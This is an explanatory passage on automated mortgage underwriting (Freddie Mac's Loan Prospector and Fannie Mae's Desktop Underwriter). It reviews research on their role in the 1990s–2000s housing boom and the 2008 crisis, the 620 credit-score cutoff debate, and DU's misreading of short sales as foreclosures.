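The placebo estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect half as large as LP's. The result for DU suggests that automation alone did not raise prices.

The size of the price effect is harder to accept than its direction. Early LP lenders increased their loans by about 5 per cent of income relative to DU lenders. Since the loans were about twice income, they grew by about 2.5 per cent. If 4.4 per cent of the loans in a ZIP code grow by that much, the average loan there grows by only about 0.1 per cent. Yet Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in LP lending raised the average loan in a ZIP code, relative to income, by about 4 per cent.

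*Discussion of "Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom"* (Vickery, 2021) raised this problem with an early draft that Johnson had written alone. Vickery, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, praised the research design but asked how the local effect could be so much larger than the effect at individual lenders, when LP adopters usually had less than 5 per cent of the market. He also pointed out that LP's standards were quite tight at first, and asked when effects should start to appear.

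The current version partly answers the question about timing, since lending and prices both respond gradually. The gap in size could have several explanations. LP lenders' rejection rates fell relative to those of DU lenders, so there may have been more buyers as well as bigger loans. Rival lenders may have relaxed their own standards to compete, which a comparison between lenders in the same ZIP code would not show. And once prices rise, most people who buy in the area need a bigger loan, whichever lender they use, so some of the 4 per cent may reflect higher prices. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan do not estimate the change in total lending, because the rules for reporting a property's location changed during the period, so the size of each contribution is unknown.

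### From 1.8 per cent to a national figure

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also estimate how the systems affected house prices nationwide. Simple multiplication roughly illustrates their method. If 4.4 points of market share raise prices by 1.8 per cent, each point raises them by about 0.4 per cent. Prices would then rise by about 25 per cent if lenders with 60 per cent of the market adopted the new rules.

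Their own, more careful calculation puts the effect at a 16 per cent rise in national house prices between 1993 and 2005. It adds up the effect of each year's new adopters, counts DU only from 1997, and assumes that each adoption's effect stops growing after three years. It also allows for smaller price rises where building is easy, which matters because the ZIP codes in the study are more urban than the country as a whole.

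Johnson and Tzur-Ilan acknowledge that this figure depends on strong assumptions. One is that later adopters had the same effect as the early ones. By 1998 many lenders were adopting the systems to cope with a rush of refinancing, so they may have used them differently from early adopters.

The calculation also assumes that local effects add up to a national one. A few lenders can offer bigger loans without affecting interest rates, but if most lenders do so and the supply of mortgage money stays the same, rates will rise and cancel some of the extra demand. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that the supply of money does seem to have grown during the boom, and that investors around the world wanted the securities guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Some buyers may also have moved their search from one area to another, which would widen the gap between local prices without raising the national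 average as much.

The national estimate has changed a good deal between drafts. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, put it at about 24 per cent for 1993 to 2002, or around three-quarters of the rise in real house prices, which implies that real prices rose by about 32 per cent. The new estimate of 16 per cent is only half of that rise, and it covers three more years in which prices kept climbing.

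The local estimate has changed much less between drafts, so it deserves more confidence than the national one. The first draft put it at 1.5 per cent for 3.6 points of market share, almost the same effect per point as in the latest version. *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025), a revision from December 2025, already gave the current figure of 1.8 per cent.

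Johnson and Tzur-Ilan note that 16 per cent is close to a figure from the economist Daniel Greenwald. In his model of the economy, raising the DTI limit from 36 to 58 per cent increases house prices by 17 per cent relative to rents. The agreement is encouraging, but Greenwald assumed the looser limit and did not test whether underwriting software caused it.

### Did distant housing markets start to move together?

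If many lenders follow the same rules, a change in those rules affects every place they lend. House prices in those places may then rise and fall together, even when no single lender operates in all of them. If they do, anyone who holds mortgages from many areas can rely less on growth in one place to offset a slump in another.

To test this, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculated the correlation in annual house price growth between pairs of counties over four five-year periods, two before the systems arrived and two after. A correlation of 1, or 100 points, means that growth in the two counties always rose and fell in step, and zero means no such relationship.

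They then measured how much the two counties shared lenders by calculating the chance that two mortgages, one picked at random from each county, came from the same lender. To do this, they multiplied each lender's market share in one county by its share in the other, then added the results for all lenders. This is the usual measure of how integrated two lending markets are.

Next, they recalculated the figure as if all the early LP users were a single lender, since those lenders now applied the same rules. The increase is the integration that the shared system added:

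added integration = (total share of LP lenders in county A × total share of LP lenders in county B) − sum over LP lenders of (share in A × share in B)

Subtracting the last term removes links that already existed because the same lender worked in both counties, and leaves the chance that the two mortgages came from different lenders that both used LP.

In Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's example, one LP lender has 10 per cent of the market in the first county and a different LP lender has 10 per cent in the second. Neither works in the other county, so the last term is zero:

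0.10 × 0.10 − 0 = 0.01

They multiply the result by 10,000 for convenience, which gives 100 units. Each unit raises the correlation between the counties' house prices by an estimated 0.27 points, so 100 units would raise it by 27 points, for example from 40 to 67.

That would be a huge change, but the example is far from typical. The standard deviation of added integration is only 3.89 units, which is what two lenders with about 2 per cent of the market each would produce. An increase of that size raises the correlation by about 1 point, from 40 to 41. For comparison, making the two counties' population growth more similar by one standard deviation raises the correlation by about 1.7 points.

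The formula also stops working at high levels of adoption. If many separate lenders used LP and together held 30 per cent of each county's market, the added integration would be about 900 units. At 0.27 points each, the correlation would rise by 243 points, which is impossible because it cannot exceed 100. The study shows that shared software linked housing markets slightly when few lenders used it, but it cannot show how strong the link became once most lenders did.

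The DU results fit the idea that new rules were responsible. Up to 1998, counties linked by early DU lenders showed no increase in correlation. When the period extends to 2003, each unit of added integration through DU raises the correlation by about 0.12 points, compared with 0.39 for LP. One would expect this delay if DU had few new rules to transmit before 1997. But the later figures are less reliable because the measure uses market shares from 1993, which by then were a poor guide to who used which system.

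Johnson and Tzur-Ilan tried to rule out other explanations by comparing county pairs within the same pair of metropolitan regions, such as different combinations of one county near Houston and one near Dallas. They also adjusted for how many loans in each county went to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or government insurance, since common rules for those loans could link prices without any software. The estimates for LP stayed the same.

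### The case that expectations drove the boom

Foote and colleagues agree that technology loosened income limits in the 1990s. But they attribute the housing boom of the 2000s to a widespread belief that prices would keep rising.

Their argument rests on which borrowers increased their mortgages. A looser income limit should help people whom the old limit held back, and they expect most of these to have lower incomes. If everyone expects prices to rise, on the other hand, households at all income levels will want to borrow more. To tell these apart, Foote and colleagues estimated the following relationship separately for each year:

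log(mortgage) = α + β × log(income)

If β is 1, a household with 10 per cent more income has a mortgage about 10 per cent larger. If poorer households' mortgages grow faster than richer ones', β falls. If all mortgages grow by the same percentage, α rises and β stays where it is. These invented figures show the difference:

| | Mortgage on income of $40,000 | Mortgage on income of $120,000 | β |
|---|---|---|---|
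| At the start | $80,000 | $240,000 | 1.0 |
| After lenders relax an income limit | $100,000 | $240,000 | 0.8 |
| After everyone expects higher prices | $120,000 | $360,000 | 1.0 |

β fell during the 1990s in both government lending records and a national housing survey, then stayed stable in the 2000s while the average mortgage grew rapidly. Foote and colleagues conclude that the loosening came before the main boom, and that mortgages grew during the boom because buyers and lenders were optimistic. According to the Boston Fed's summary of *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit*, larger mortgages were "a consequence—not a cause" of higher prices.

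This was a reply to an influential argument by the economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi that credit in the boom had grown disproportionately among poorer borrowers. Lenders did make relatively more new mortgages in low-income areas, but Foote and colleagues found in related work that borrowers there also ended more old ones, so total debt grew at about the same rate across income groups. Borrowers and brokers were known to sometimes exaggerate incomes in the lending records, so the researchers used the neighbourhood's typical income instead. They also used incomes from the housing survey, which people had no reason to inflate to get a loan.

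However, the fall in β does not perfectly match the timing of automated underwriting. It was under way from 1990, several years before LP and DU came out. Foote and colleagues accept that special programmes for lower-income borrowers may explain some of the early decline, but they doubt that policy explains all of it, because β stayed low after policy changed.

They also found a sign of looser income limits in home ownership. People who expect their pay to rise, such as young graduates, gain the most when lenders put less weight on current income. After 1994, ownership rose sharply among households headed by people aged 25 to 29 with at least some college education, but barely changed among less educated households of the same age. Many of the new owners would probably have bought eventually, but the looser rules let them buy sooner.

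Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2018), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit*, an earlier version of the study, suggested that more buyers did not have to mean higher prices because some of the extra homes came from landlords. When a tenant buys a house from a landlord, there is one more owner and one more owner-occupied home, so the price does not have to rise. In most periods, more American homes pass from owners to renters than the other way round. In the late 1990s the flow reversed, and by 1997–99 a net 247,000 homes a year were moving from rental to ownership. The usual direction returned in the 2000s, when prices were rising fastest.

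Foote and colleagues also compared house prices in richer and poorer ZIP codes of the same cities. If looser income limits were pushing up prices, they expected poorer areas to show the effect first. But between 1996 and 2002, prices in poorer areas did not rise faster than those in richer ones. They did after 2002, and again after 2012, when mortgages were hard to get. Foote and colleagues suggest that whenever housing becomes expensive, buyers turn to cheaper areas, whether credit is loose or tight.

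### What the dispute turns on

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan have two main replies. One is that comparing rich and poor areas cannot detect a loosening that helped borrowers at all income levels. If the new rules raised demand in both kinds of area, the gap between their prices would not change. In their data the extra borrowing was spread across the income distribution, but the estimates for each income group are imprecise, so Foote and colleagues could be partly right.

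Foote and colleagues looked for effects soon after the systems came out, but lenders were slow to adopt them. The growth in the systems' use matches the path of national house prices more closely than their release dates do. This makes it more plausible that the software helped raise prices, but many other things also grew in the late 1990s, so the match alone is weak evidence.

The conversion of rented homes is a better objection to a large price effect, because the market really can absorb new buyers that way. But if Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's local results are right, conversions cannot have absorbed all of them, since prices rose where LP lenders were strong. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also found that builders responded only slightly. In counties with one standard deviation more LP lending, the number of homes grew by an extra 0.24 per cent over ten years.

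Both sides have trouble explaining the timing. Use of DU and LP levelled off around 2001, so the direct effect of adoption should have faded before prices grew fastest in the mid-2000s. Expectations can explain why prices kept accelerating, but Foote and colleagues leave open why people became so optimistic.

The two explanations may be connected. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that the gap between ZIP codes with more and less LP lending went on widening after 1996, and by 2000 it had roughly doubled. To see whether expectations could account for this, they built a simple model in which the amount that households spend on a home depends on the yearly cost of owning it:

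yearly cost = property tax and insurance + mortgage rate + wear and tear − expected price growth

For 1993, tax and insurance came to 1.8 per cent of the home's value, the mortgage rate was 7.3 per cent and wear and tear was 2 per cent. The other figures imply expected price growth of about 5.3 per cent, which leaves a yearly cost of about 5.8 per cent of the home's value. Because this cost is small, a slight change in expected growth makes a big difference. If people expect prices to grow by an extra 0.1 percentage points a year, the cost falls to 5.7 per cent, and in the model they spend nearly 2 per cent more on housing.

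In the model, households form their expectations from past price growth, with more weight on recent years. A one-time loosening of credit raises prices, which raises expectations, which raises prices again. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan roughly reproduced the path of the real data this way. But to get the best fit, they chose how strongly households react to past growth, so the exercise shows only that feedback could explain the pattern.

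If there was feedback of this kind, some of the later optimism could be traced to the new lending rules, and it would be too simple to ask whether credit or expectations caused the boom. Foote and colleagues came close to this view in 2018, starting from expectations rather than credit. They suggested that the technology may have enlarged the boom by making it easier for people to act on optimistic beliefs. Nobody has yet measured how much smaller the boom would have been if lenders had automated the old rules and left the DTI limit at 36 per cent.

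## What part did automated underwriting play in the 2008 crisis?

Before the 2008 crisis, lenders and investors used different software to judge different kinds of loans. DU and LP assessed loans for the GSEs to buy. Subprime lenders, which served borrowers with damaged credit, used in-house programs, other firms' programs and the GSEs' systems. They sold most of their loans to Wall Street firms, which pooled them into private-label securities (securities not guaranteed by a GSE or the government). Credit rating agencies, chiefly Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, then ran the pools through their own models to judge how safe the securities were.

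The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which Congress created to explain the crisis, concluded that the GSEs contributed to it but were not a primary cause. It found that Wall Street was securitising a third more loans than the two companies at the height of the boom. Among borrowers with credit scores below 660, it found that 6.2 per cent of GSE loans were seriously delinquent by the end of 2008, compared with 28.3 per cent of loans in Wall Street's private-label securities. This gap makes it hard to blame the crisis mainly on DU and LP, although it does not measure the quality of the software, because the GSE borrowers may have had larger down payments or better paperwork.

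The ratings failed too. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) notes that an index tied to subprime securities with the top AAA rating fell by about 45 per cent in the eight months from July 2007. The paper tries to explain why the models behind those ratings were so wrong.

### How a default model goes wrong without a bug

A default model is fitted to loans that lenders have already made, so its predictions hold only while lenders keep choosing borrowers in the same way. Suppose 100 applicants all have a credit score of 620 and a 10 per cent down payment, and ten of them would default. A careful loan officer phones their employers, queries a suspicious appraisal, and turns away six of those ten. The lender makes the other 94 loans, and four default. A model fitted to these records will put the default risk for such borrowers at 4.3 per cent.

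If the officer stops making the calls, the lender makes all 100 loans and ten default. The scores and down payments are the same, and the model's arithmetic is still correct, but the default rate is more than twice the prediction. This is an example of the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument from the 1970s that statistical relationships can fail when people change their behaviour. The 1990s research on debt-to-income ratios had the same weakness, because it relied on loans that cautious underwriters had already screened.

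Rajan and colleagues argue that selling loans gave lenders a reason to stop collecting soft information, which a lender cannot easily document or prove to anyone else. An example is a well-founded suspicion that the borrower is about to lose a job. Soft information costs money to collect. A lender that keeps the loan gets that money back through fewer defaults, but an investor who sees only hard information, such as a credit score, pays the same price whether or not the lender looked further. In the paper's mathematical model, lenders investigate borderline applicants when they sell few of their loans, and stop investigating anyone when they sell enough of them.

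### Fitted in one period, applied in another

To test this, Rajan and colleagues used records of subprime loans that went into private-label securities between 1997 and 2006. The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30 per cent to almost 85 per cent over those years. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in borrowers' interest rates. By 2006 they explained nearly half, which suggests that lenders had come to rely on little other information.

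The researchers then built a default model similar in design to S&P's. They fitted it to loans from 1997–2000, when lenders securitised about 35 per cent of subprime loans. They used it to predict defaults within two years on loans from 2001–2006, when lenders securitised an average of about 70 per cent. It predicted too few defaults in every year. For loans made in 2004, it predicted a default rate of about 6 per cent, but the actual rate was 13.9 per cent. Falling house prices cannot explain that error, because national prices did not fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007.

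They can explain part of the later ones. The table shows how far the actual default rate exceeded the prediction, in percentage points:

| Version of the model | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, to loans from 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted each year with newer loans | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, and given the later change in house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

The last version used house prices from the two years after each loan, which no real forecaster could have known. This removed about 40 per cent of the remaining error for 2005 and 60 per cent for 2006. Prices may account for somewhat more, because the data were state averages and would have missed steeper falls in particular neighbourhoods.

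The pattern of the prediction errors supports the screening explanation. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, whom lenders most needed to investigate. For loans made from 2003 onwards, they were also larger when the borrower had supplied little documentation. As a check, the researchers used slightly older loans to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, and the average error was close to zero. In the published version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) stress that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even when other information suggested a worse borrower.

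Securitisation cannot be the whole explanation, however. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, repeated the exercise with loans made between 2004 and 2016, including ones that lenders kept or sold to the GSEs. They tested both logistic regression, the standard statistical method, and random forests, a machine-learning method. Both quickly became inaccurate when applied to later loans, even after 2008, when the private-label market had almost disappeared. Their explanation is that the facts on an application do not have a stable relationship with later changes in house prices and household finances.

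The two studies also suggest different remedies. Rajan and colleagues warn that using more years of historical data can make predictions worse by mixing periods when lenders behaved differently. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest.

Neither study tested DU or LP. Rajan and colleagues' results apply most directly to the rating agencies, whose models used much the same hard information as the researchers' own.

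### What the rating agencies had in common

A rating agency decides how much loss the junior investors in a pool must absorb before the holders of the AAA securities lose anything. If the agencies had understood which pools were getting riskier, they would have required this cushion to be bigger for those pools. Rajan and colleagues compared the cushions on pools from 2005 and 2006 with the errors of their own default model. The relationship was weak at best, so investors in the pools where defaults most exceeded the model's predictions had little extra protection.

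S&P, Moody's and Fitch each had their own model, but all three estimated risk from hard information such as the credit score and the property's location. In November 2007, S&P raised its predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60 per cent and reduced the weight it gave to credit scores. By then, investors around the world owned securities rated under the old assumptions.

The agencies and their customers also misjudged house prices. Rajan and colleagues cite Gerardi and colleagues, who found that analysts could have predicted how sharply foreclosures would rise if prices fell. Analysts' reports from the time suggest they thought such a fall was unlikely. Even a model that correctly predicts the effects of a price fall can produce reassuring forecasts if its users assume prices will not fall.

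Few lenders or investors could avoid these errors by going elsewhere. Bank regulators used ratings to help set how much capital banks had to hold, and many investors would buy only highly rated securities. Rajan and colleagues warn that relying on a handful of agencies amplifies any error in the agencies' models. The Commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". The agencies' models come closest to a damaging monoculture of all the models involved in the crisis.

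### The jump at a credit score of 620

Before the crisis, lenders made noticeably more loans to borrowers with a credit score of 620 than to those with 619. The loans at 620 also defaulted more often, even though a higher score should mean a lower risk.

Benjamin Keys and three colleagues, including Seru and Vig, saw this as evidence that securitisation had made lenders careless. In their account, the firms that pooled mortgages followed a rule of thumb and bought loans more readily if the borrower scored 620 or above. A lender was therefore less likely to have to keep a 620 loan and had less reason to check the borrower. Since people with scores of 619 and 620 are almost identical, comparing them is a little like running an experiment.

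Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that the jump was real but trace it to the GSEs' guidelines of the mid-1990s, which called for particular care with credit scores below 620. Fannie Mae had found that borrowers at or below that score were a very small group but accounted for about half of eventual defaults. Neither Fannie Mae nor Freddie Mac refused to buy loans below 620, but lenders that sold to them had agreed by contract to follow the guidelines.

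The companies also coded the cutoff into DU and LP. The systems calculated risk smoothly across the range of scores, but overriding rules treated 619 differently from 620. The systems were more likely to refer an applicant at 619 to a human underwriter, who would ask for more documents and perhaps an interview. This removed some of the bad risks, so the loans just below the line performed better. Underwriters had done no better than chance in Freddie Mac's own test in the 1990s, so the benefit may have come more from the extra documents than from their judgment.

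Bubb and Kaufman use a simple model to show why a sensible lender might have a cutoff at all. Let x be the chance that a borrower repays, c the cost of an investigation as a share of the loan, and s the share of would-be defaulters that an investigation catches. If a default loses the whole loan, investigating is worthwhile when

s × (1 − x) > c, or x < 1 − c/s

If an investigation costs 1 per cent of the loan and catches a fifth of would-be defaulters, the lender should investigate any applicant whose chance of repaying is below 95 per cent. Just above that line, 5 per cent of loans default, compared with about 4 per cent just below it, where the lender investigates. Defaults therefore jump at the line even if the lender keeps every loan.

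To decide between the explanations, Bubb and Kaufman used data on loans that lenders kept and loans they sold. If easier selling had caused the jump, the share of loans sold should also have risen abruptly at 620. It did not, although the number of loans and the default rate both jumped there and at 660, the other score in the GSEs' guidelines. Lenders still used the cutoffs in 2008 and 2009, after the private-label market had shut down.

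Keys and colleagues replied that combining GSE and private-label loans had hidden a jump in the private market. But Bubb and Kaufman found that the markets were not separate, since at least 18 per cent of the loans in their main 2003–2007 sample had been held by both a GSE and a private-label pool at different times. They also found the same pattern among jumbo loans, which are too large for the GSEs to buy. Their explanation of the cutoff seems better. It removes an important part of the case against securitisation, but securitisation may still be to blame, because Rajan and colleagues' evidence does not depend on the cutoff.

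Bubb and Kaufman's account also changes how the cutoff relates to monoculture. If Keys and colleagues were right, lenders relaxed their screening at 620 because each had a financial reason to, and the lesson would be about incentives. In Bubb and Kaufman's account, lenders did so because two companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had written the number into guidelines and software that nearly everyone used. Lenders applied the rule well beyond the loans it was meant for. The subprime and jumbo lender IndyMac used the two companies' software for loans that went into private-label securities, and the firms that created those securities often required lenders to use it.

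A shared cutoff means lenders across the country give the same borrowers less attention. If 620 was too low for a particular kind of loan, they would all have checked the same people too little. But the cutoff also got thousands of lenders to investigate applicants below 620 more carefully, which Bubb and Kaufman see as evidence that large buyers could partly control lenders' behaviour.

### Did DU and LP accept riskier loans?

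The Commission's members disagreed about the GSEs. The majority found that the GSEs "followed rather than led Wall Street" in buying risky mortgages. Wallison's *Dissenting Statement* (2011) blamed government housing policy, which raised the required share of GSE purchases serving low- and moderate-income households from 30 per cent in the early 1990s to 56 per cent in 2008. The other three dissenters, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, saw many interacting causes.

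Wallison counted 27 million subprime and Alt-A mortgages in mid-2008, about half of all U.S. mortgages. Alt-A loans have a weakness other than the borrower's credit, such as missing documents or interest-only payments. By his count, the GSEs held or guaranteed 12 million of these loans, and private-label securities and similar private holdings accounted for 7.8 million. But the private loans were larger on average and totaled $1.9 trillion, against $1.8 trillion for the GSEs.

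The data came from Edward Pinto, a former chief credit officer of Fannie Mae. Min's *Faulty Conclusions Based on Shoddy Foundations* argues that they were badly flawed. One problem is that Pinto classed any loan to a borrower with a credit score below 660 as subprime. This hides a large difference, since the Commission's figures show that GSE loans to such borrowers became delinquent far less often than private-label ones.

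Even if Wallison's totals are right, they include loans that never went through DU or LP, so they cannot show how many risky loans the two systems accepted between 2004 and 2007, or whether the systems' rules became looser in those years. Wallison did quote a 2005 report from the federal housing department that connects automation with riskier lending. According to the passage in The Washington Times (2011), regulators had encouraged lenders to serve lower-income and minority households, some of them higher risk, and lenders responded "with low-downpayment loans and automated underwriting". The passage describes how lending changed but does not measure how much the software contributed.

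In November 2001, before the boom, the mortgage insurer MGIC said that the GSEs' systems were approving more loans with high debt-to-income ratios and low credit scores, and that this was partly to blame for its rising delinquencies. Inside Mortgage Finance's *MGIC Links AU to Third Quarter Delinquencies* (2001) put MGIC's losses for the quarter at $43.5 million, up from $21.4 million a year earlier. MGIC had its own money at stake in the systems' decisions because private insurers cover the first part of the loss on a loan, typically between 12 and 35 per cent of it, according to MGIC's *Credit Risk Retention* (2011), a letter to regulators.

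The complaint fits the evidence that LP had become much more lenient by 2000. But Inside Mortgage Finance also reported that the delinquency rate on MGIC's ordinary business had risen only from 2.19 to 2.41 per cent in nine months. The American economy was in recession, and an insurer has an interest in blaming someone else's software for its losses. The complaint is good evidence that DU and LP were accepting riskier loans by 2001, but weak evidence of how much damage this did later.

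Automation may also have reduced paperwork. A Duke University memo on the history of underwriting quotes Hank Cunningham, a former mortgage banker in North Carolina, who recalled that lenders began to drop documents they had previously collected and keep only those the software required.

### What different systems could have caught

Using more underwriting systems would have done little about false information. The Duke memo describes brokers and lenders who invented incomes, worked with dishonest appraisers to inflate house values, and added fake co-signers. If a broker reports an income of $9,000 a month for someone who earns $5,000, five different scorecards will all use the $9,000 figure. Having one lender check the income with the employer would help more than adding four scorecards.

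More varied software would not have fixed the incentives either. Subprime lenders already used a wider range of software than the lenders that sold to the GSEs, and their loans performed far worse. The Commission also found that loan purchasers and the firms creating securities ignored the results of their own due diligence.

Foote and colleagues see the belief that house prices would keep rising as the main cause of the boom, and that belief would have affected separate systems too. Modellers who fit different formulas to the same years of rising prices are likely to make similar mistakes. Kiefer and Mayock's two methods work very differently, but both failed on later loans. A separate system would have helped only if it had used different data, or if its owner had been willing to assume a national fall in prices and lose business to competitors that did not assume one.

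Variety could have helped most where a shared rule or model was itself the problem. If lenders had chosen their own credit-score cutoffs, a badly placed cutoff would have affected fewer loans. If one of the major rating agencies had doubted low-documentation loans before 2007, investors would at least have had a warning.

But the benefit depends on whether a loan needs every system's approval or only one. Suppose five systems each accept 10 per cent of bad loans, and their errors are unrelated. A broker who can take a bad loan to all five has a 41 per cent chance that at least one will accept it, compared with 10 per cent if every lender uses the same system. Having several systems therefore protects applicants from mistaken rejections but can also let more bad loans through.

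The result is the opposite if a loan must pass two systems, such as the lender's and a mortgage insurer's. If the systems' errors were unrelated, only 1 per cent of bad loans would pass both. An insurer such as MGIC could have provided this second check by applying its own scorecard and refusing to cover loans that failed it, whatever DU or LP had recommended.

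## What happened when the shared system made a mistake?

A short sale is the sale of a home for less than the owner owes on the mortgage, with the lender's consent. Many Americans sold this way after the 2008 crash to avoid foreclosure, in which the lender takes the house. Both damage the borrower's credit record, but lenders typically lose more in a foreclosure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Short sales routinely show up in credit reports as foreclosures* (2013). Fannie Mae made borrowers wait up to seven years for a new loan after a foreclosure, but as little as two after a short sale. Until late 2013, Desktop Underwriter (DU) misclassified many short sales as foreclosures, and lenders turned away people who had waited long enough.

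### How a 9 became a foreclosure

Raymond Rydman completed a short sale in June 2011 and applied for a mortgage in 2013. He later became one of three plaintiffs in *Shaw v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc.* (2018), in which the Ninth Circuit explained what happened to applications like his.

Lenders send borrower information to the credit bureaus in a standard format called Metro 2. Under the industry's guide, they were supposed to report a short sale by combining a status code for a closed account with a comment that the borrower had paid "in full for less than the full balance". Experian translated this into its own code, 68, which has the same meaning. Code 68 automatically put a 9 at the front of the account's payment history, a row of digits that shows how the borrower paid over time. The 9 could also indicate an insurance claim or a bankruptcy, among other things, so a reader needed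 the 68 to know what had happened. Experian never used a leading 9 for a foreclosure, which got an 8 and the code 94.

Rydman's prospective lender ran his application through DU, which relied on the digit in his payment history. Fannie Mae had programmed DU to treat a 9 the same as an 8, so it identified a possible foreclosure. A foreclosure would have ruled out a Fannie Mae loan until 2018, and the lender rejected him.

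| | Short sale | Foreclosure |
|---|---|---|
| First digit of Experian's payment history | 9 | 8 |
| Experian's account code | 68 | 94 |
| How DU classed it until 2013 | Foreclosure | Foreclosure |
| Fannie Mae's minimum wait at the time | 2 years | 7 years |

Fannie Mae had Experian's instructions and conceded that it knew the rule was flagging accounts that were not foreclosures. It may have meant the rule as a precaution, because the bureaus did not use the codes uniformly and its employees had seen foreclosures coded with a 9. Fannie Mae could end up with a risky loan if DU missed a real foreclosure, whereas false alarms hurt borrowers.

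The waiting period was a fixed rule, so a borrower could not offset the supposed foreclosure with other strengths, as a scorecard would have allowed. George Albright, who had completed a short sale in Florida in 2010, had a credit score of 720, a 20 per cent down payment and plenty of income, but lenders kept rejecting him. Most of the damage came from the longer wait. Wu (2013), a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center, points out that recording a short sale as a foreclosure might make little difference to a credit score.

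### Why borrowers could not find the error

A borrower who suspected a mistake could not find it by checking their Experian credit report, because the version given to consumers described the account as "paid in settlement" and left out the 9. Pamela Marron, Albright's mortgage broker, found that the foreclosure did not show up on the combined report from the three bureaus either. It appeared only after the lender ran the loan through DU. All three plaintiffs in the Experian case disputed their records, but the records were accurate, so there was nothing in them to correct.

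Borrowers began complaining to Experian in 2010. Over the next two years, several sources told the company that DU was misreading the 9. Experian raised the matter with Fannie Mae, but neither company changed its codes.

Banks and credit bureaus blamed the mistake on the lack of a specific short-sale code in Metro 2. According to CBS News' *Fannie Mae to fix glitch that rejected borrowers*, Fannie Mae's spokesman said the problem was not with DU, which took its data from lenders and bureaus. A dedicated code would have made the mistake less likely. But Experian's code 68 already identified a short sale, and the plaintiffs could not name any other Experian customer, out of about 15,000, whose software misread it.

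The 9 may not have been the only trigger for DU's foreclosure message. In *Code Red On Mortgage Credit* (2020), the broker Marron recalls that the message appeared whenever the payment history contained a digit from 5 to 9, which meant payments more than 120 days late. If so, the problem was wider than the court cases suggest. Marron adds that lenders often told homeowners they had to fall behind on payments before they could get help with a short sale.

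### What a second system and an appeal could do

Other underwriting systems correctly identified the short sales of all three plaintiffs. John Shaw ran his details through DU, which reported a foreclosure, but his bank used Freddie Mac's system and gave him a loan. Kenneth Coke got a mortgage in 2012 from a bank that used a different system. When the bank tried DU for another loan the next year, DU reported a foreclosure. The bank eventually lent to Coke after checking Experian's codes, though he says he had to pay a higher interest rate. A year after his rejection, Rydman found a lender that did not use DU. He estimated that the delay cost him about $55,000.

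The cases of three people who eventually got loans show why switching could work, but not how often it did. DU had misinterpreted the credit bureaus' data, so a system that interpreted the same data differently, such as Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector (LP), could avoid the error.

The systems also differed in how they handled a serious problem. A Freddie Mac spokesman told CBS News that LP did not automatically reject such applicants but raised a red flag that required the lender to investigate. With DU, a lender who knew that the foreclosure was false could continue only by switching to manual underwriting, which Fannie Mae allowed but lenders seldom did.

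In *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae*, a case about the same error, Judge Robert Lasnik explained why. A lender that got a "Refer with Caution" recommendation from DU was likely to see it as a warning about the borrower. The lender also risked being unable to sell the loan, and if it underwrote by hand, it lost some of the liability protection that came with using DU. Kristin Zabriskie told two lenders that she and her husband had completed a short sale, but both still turned the couple down.

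DU would have done much less harm if a 9 had prompted a question to the lender. Lenders were supposed to get around a mistaken recommendation by underwriting the loan manually, but they had good commercial reasons not to, so manual underwriting had little value as an appeal.

A few borrowers had more success by getting their records corrected. One of Marron's clients told his story to the Wall Street Journal, and the chief executive of the bank that had handled his short sale called Marron to ask how to help. The bank changed its coding of the account, and DU approved the next application. Marron later sent other clients' files to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which contacted their lenders. Within 15 days the lenders had changed the records, and the clients could get approval. These appeals worked because they reached someone with the power to change the data. But each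 appeal fixed only one record, and these borrowers had a broker who had worked out what was wrong.

### The repair and its early troubles

Senator Bill Nelson of Florida took up the problem at a hearing on 7 May 2013. He asked the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, and to penalise those responsible if they did not fix the coding within 90 days. Fannie Mae announced a change on 22 August, according to the National Association of Realtors, which had also pressed for one. The change took effect on 16 November, about three years after borrowers began to complain.

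HomeBridge's *Fannie Mae DU 9.1 Updates* (2014), a mortgage lender's bulletin, describes how underwriters could override the mistake. After confirming that there had been no foreclosure, the underwriter typed "Confirmed CR FC Incorrect" into an explanation field on the online application and resubmitted the loan. DU then ignored the foreclosure information. Fannie Mae also narrowed the definition of a foreclosure. According to Lacy (2013), a mortgage underwriter, the new signs were an 8 in the payment record or a remark that indicated a foreclosure, and a 9 was no longer enough.

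At first the override worked only if the credit report listed both a foreclosure and a short sale, which excluded borrowers whose reports showed only the false foreclosure. Marron had clients ready to use it but found that it often failed, so she turned to the CFPB. By her account, the override was working properly in 2014.

That August, nine months after the repair, Fannie Mae raised the usual wait after a short sale from two years to four. Someone who had sold in late 2012 and was about to qualify now had to wait until late 2016, unless they could document a hardship such as a serious illness. But the new rule helped people with very small down payments, who had previously had to wait up to seven years.

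It is unclear whether the industry ever adopted a proper short-sale code. The court in the Experian case found that the credit bureaus had approved one in early 2013, but in December of that year Wu wrote that Metro 2 still had none. Marron said the same in 2020, just after the override failed for another client.

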